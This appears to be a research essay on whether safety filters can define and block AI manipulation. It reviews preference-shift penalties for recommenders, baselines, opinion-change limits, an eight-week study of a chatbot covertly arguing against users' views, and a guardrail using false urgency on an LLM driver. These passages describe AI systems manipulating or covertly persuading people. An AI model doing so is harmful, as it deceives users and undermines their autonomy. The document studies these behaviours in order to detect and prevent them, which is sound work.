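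*Intent* is present if one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message produced while the system tries random actions. As with deception, the same words can come from different plans. The law also has to identify intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) notes that the Act's ban concerns manipulative techniques used "purposefully". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects. Unlike a court, which can weigh such evidence afterwards, a filter has to decide before the message goes out.

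*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It comes closest to being a state, because it concerns what someone knows at a given moment. But a chatbot can't observe that knowledge directly, and asking people whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them may prompt them to say yes. It's also unclear whether they would have to know that an AI is involved, how it was trained, or how it chooses its words. A program can at least record what the chatbot has disclosed.

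By one definition of *harm* that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. A filter can't check this directly, because it has data only from the run in which the action happened. It can't check secrecy directly for the same reason. Influence can also bypass deliberation and still do good. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they object greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia.

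### Penalising shifts in preferences

The closest existing proposal avoids defining manipulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences and penalise it when those changes depart from ones they consider safe.

The model represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The product uₜ · xₜ, called engagement, is the item's value to the user. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a neural network infers them from records of what users saw and chose. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The network can then simulate how users would change under a recommender before anyone deploys it.

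The departure from safe preferences is

D = Σₜ E[ uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ ],

where uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for the preferences the user would have had after a safe change. As an illustration, picture preferences and items as arrows of length 1. A user's arrow starts at 130° and the recommender turns it to 270°. An item at 270° is now worth 1 to the user, but it would have been worth cos 140°, or −0.77, to the user's earlier self. Choosing it adds 1.77 to D if the earlier preferences are the safe ones.

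Carroll and colleagues use two versions of "safe". One is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that shows random items, uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ, which they use as a substitute for having no recommender. Their training then maximises

Σₜ E[ uₜ · xₜ + ν₁ u₀ · xₜ + ν₂ uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ · xₜ ],

with equal weights on all three terms in the experiment.

The experiments used simulated users who behave more predictably when they hold certain preferences, which gives a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table compares recommenders that look one step ahead with ones trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for long-term engagement.

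| Value of the chosen items, judged by | One step, no penalty | RL, no penalty | One step, penalty | RL, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement, but the recommender chose items that users would earlier have found worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less informative because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

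These figures come from training and testing on the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model of the users for both, the penalised recommender still did better. But the model estimated the sum for the unpenalised, more manipulative recommender at 7.17, about twice the true figure of 3.36. They haven't tested the method on real people, and they call it a first step.

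A penalty is also weaker than a filter, because enough engagement can outweigh the penalty for a large shift. A designer could instead set a hard limit, with ε − D as the margin function, but D is a poor measure for this because it can be negative. For the penalised RL recommender, D measured against initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, which means users valued what they chose less than they would have under their initial preferences. A recommender could therefore offset a large shift in a user's interest in one subject by dulling their interest in another. Preventing this would require a separate limit for each step.

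### Choosing the baseline

Whichever measure a designer uses, the failure set depends on what counts as a safe change. If the baseline is the initial preferences, all change is suspect, so a therapy chatbot couldn't help a client out of unhealthy habits of thought. A baseline without the AI allows for natural change, but it can be defined in several ways. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list a random feed, a newest-first feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all.

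Suppose a user's politics would become more extreme with a newest-first feed and stay moderate with a random one. A recommender that keeps the user moderate would violate a strict limit on how far the user's views may differ from those the newest-first feed would produce, but satisfy the same limit measured against the random feed. Someone has to choose which feed to compare against, and for political content that is a political decision.

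Knowing more about the user wouldn't settle whether manipulation can be written as a state to avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes complete knowledge of a person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and of how an AI's actions change it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third step on, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

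Most people would call that manipulation. But if the example replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads at first and later loves, every number would stay the same, so a filter with θ in its state would have to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right objective.

They define influence as any difference from what would happen if the AI did nothing:

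P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

A rule against all influence would require the two sides to be equal. In most of their examples, the only policy that is then optimal is to do nothing. They also propose a less strict rule, which allows influence if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction:

U_θ(policy) ≥ U_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where U_θ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state θ. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, because his original self objects. It also denies him the piano lessons. The six other objectives they compare have flaws too, and most of them can reward influence that the person wouldn't want.

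### A limit on changes of opinion

A designer might settle for a simple numerical limit, such as letting a chatbot move a user's opinion by at most 0.1 point a day on a scale from 1 to 5. The chatbot could still move a user from one end of the scale to the other in 40 days, turning a firm opponent of some policy into a firm supporter without breaking the limit.

The rule fails because its state contains only yesterday's opinion and today's. If the filter also stores the starting opinion, o₀, the margin can be 0.5 − |o − o₀|, which accounts for the total shift from o₀, however slowly it happens. A control barrier function can then spread the permitted change over time. With γ = 0.1, the chatbot may use up to a tenth of the remaining margin each day, which is 0.05 points on the first day and 0.045 on the second if it uses the full allowance. After eight weeks at that limit, the total shift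 is just under 0.5.

But people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the following cases, the user starts at 2.

| What happens | Opinion without the AI | Opinion with the AI | Change from the start | Change due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The news changes the user's mind, and the chatbot stays neutral | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The chatbot talks the user out of taking the news seriously | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
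| The chatbot slips arguments into unrelated conversations | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The user asks for the best counterarguments and finds them convincing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 0.5 on the change in opinion from the start flags the neutral chatbot and misses the one that keeps the user from changing their mind. A limit on the change due to the AI gets both cases right, but it requires the second column, the opinion the user would have had without the chatbot. No program can store that opinion, because it never forms once the user has talked to the chatbot. Even with that column, the last two rows would be identical.

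### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can estimate the missing column for a group by giving some people an ordinary chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

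| | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 95% confidence interval for the one-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change could be zero. The limit of 0.1 point a day would flag the open conversation and pass the covert campaign, even though people could recognise the open attempt and argue back. A limit on opinion change therefore detects effective influence, which needn't be manipulative.

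The covert effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the arguments. Four in ten never did, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. Among those who did, the estimated change was still only about 0.09 points, though even a small shift could matter in a close election. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they note that a model trained to persuade might have a larger effect.

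A filter inside one person's chatbot couldn't have measured this effect, because it is an average calculated by comparing groups of people. A company or regulator could use the same comparison to detect that a chatbot is shifting opinions, but only after it has shifted them.

### Shouting at a driver

Some safety filters can work only by influencing people. Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail, ReGuard, as an adviser that could prevent a crash only by writing to a driver. The driver was itself a language model. One version had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if it sounded very urgent and otherwise deliberately chose a different direction.

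| When ReGuard gives advice | Driver | Comparison | Success in comparison | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | ordinary | untrained adviser | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| At every step | heeds only urgency | untrained adviser | 42.9% | 53.3% |
| When the driver's plan looks unsafe | ordinary | no adviser | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| When the driver's plan looks unsafe | heeds only urgency | no adviser | 26.4% | 41.6% |

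In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle to the driver who heeds only urgency and put the recommended action in capitals. It simply advised the ordinary driver to steer left.

ReGuard's prompt contained the correct action, calculated by a policy with access to the car's exact position, so ReGuard didn't have to work out where to steer. The prompt also described how the driver who heeds only urgency would react. The experiment therefore tests whether training on crashes can improve the wording of advice, but it doesn't show that a guardrail can discover a person's weak points by itself.

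The capitals may not be manipulative, even though they work by alarming the driver and add no information. The pressure is in plain view, the danger is real and the driver presumably wants to avoid a crash. Carroll and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about graphic warnings against smoking, which tell people nothing new but don't seem clearly manipulative. They suggest that influence is persuasion if the person is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person is aware but doesn't agree. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around that process by deceiving them.

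The version that gives advice at every step is harder to defend. Since this driver disobeys any message that doesn't sound urgent, the adviser has to raise a false alarm to keep the car going straight on an open track, and the margin function doesn't penalise false alarms. Giving advice only when the driver's plan looks unsafe reduces the problem, but ReGuard still intervened at 72.4% of steps with this driver, often enough that a person might soon stop listening.

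Consent could settle some cases. A driver could agree in advance to loud warnings, much as Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a social network next month. They also mention asking for approval afterwards, but that is weaker evidence because the influence may have produced the approval, as it did with Bob.

### Rules on means

A filter can't check whether influence was legitimate, but it can forbid particular methods. One such rule is that a message may claim urgency only if the danger is real. In the driving test, ReGuard already estimates the safety value of the driver's intended action, Q(z, a), so the rule could be

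if the message claims urgency, then Q(z, a) < ε.

This is a safety property. To enforce it, the filter needs a classifier that detects claims of urgency and a reliable estimate of Q. It doesn't need an estimate of what the driver believes or would have done without advice. For a shop's chatbot, the corresponding rule would allow "only two left" when the stock database lists two.

Another rule could require a chatbot with instructions to promote a view to say so before it argues for that view. The filter would store only whether the chatbot has made this disclosure, and would block the arguments until it has. Unlike the limit on opinion change, this rule would stop the covert campaign for or against a basic income and allow a conversation that began with the disclosure.

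However, the company that writes the secret instruction usually also runs the filter and could switch the rule off. Velez and colleagues propose that outside auditors send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for replies that become more political. This check doesn't rely on the company, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

Disclosure may also do little to weaken the influence itself. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels. Such labels don't disclose a message's aim, so a more specific warning might work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*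 (2026) examines an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation, and uses changes in belief to judge whether it helps.

Rules against hidden aims and false urgency would also not cover the most effective known method of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely by supplying more information, faster. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it was limited to human speed and message length. A filter could easily enforce these limits by counting words and seconds, but they would apply equally when a user had asked for a thorough explanation.
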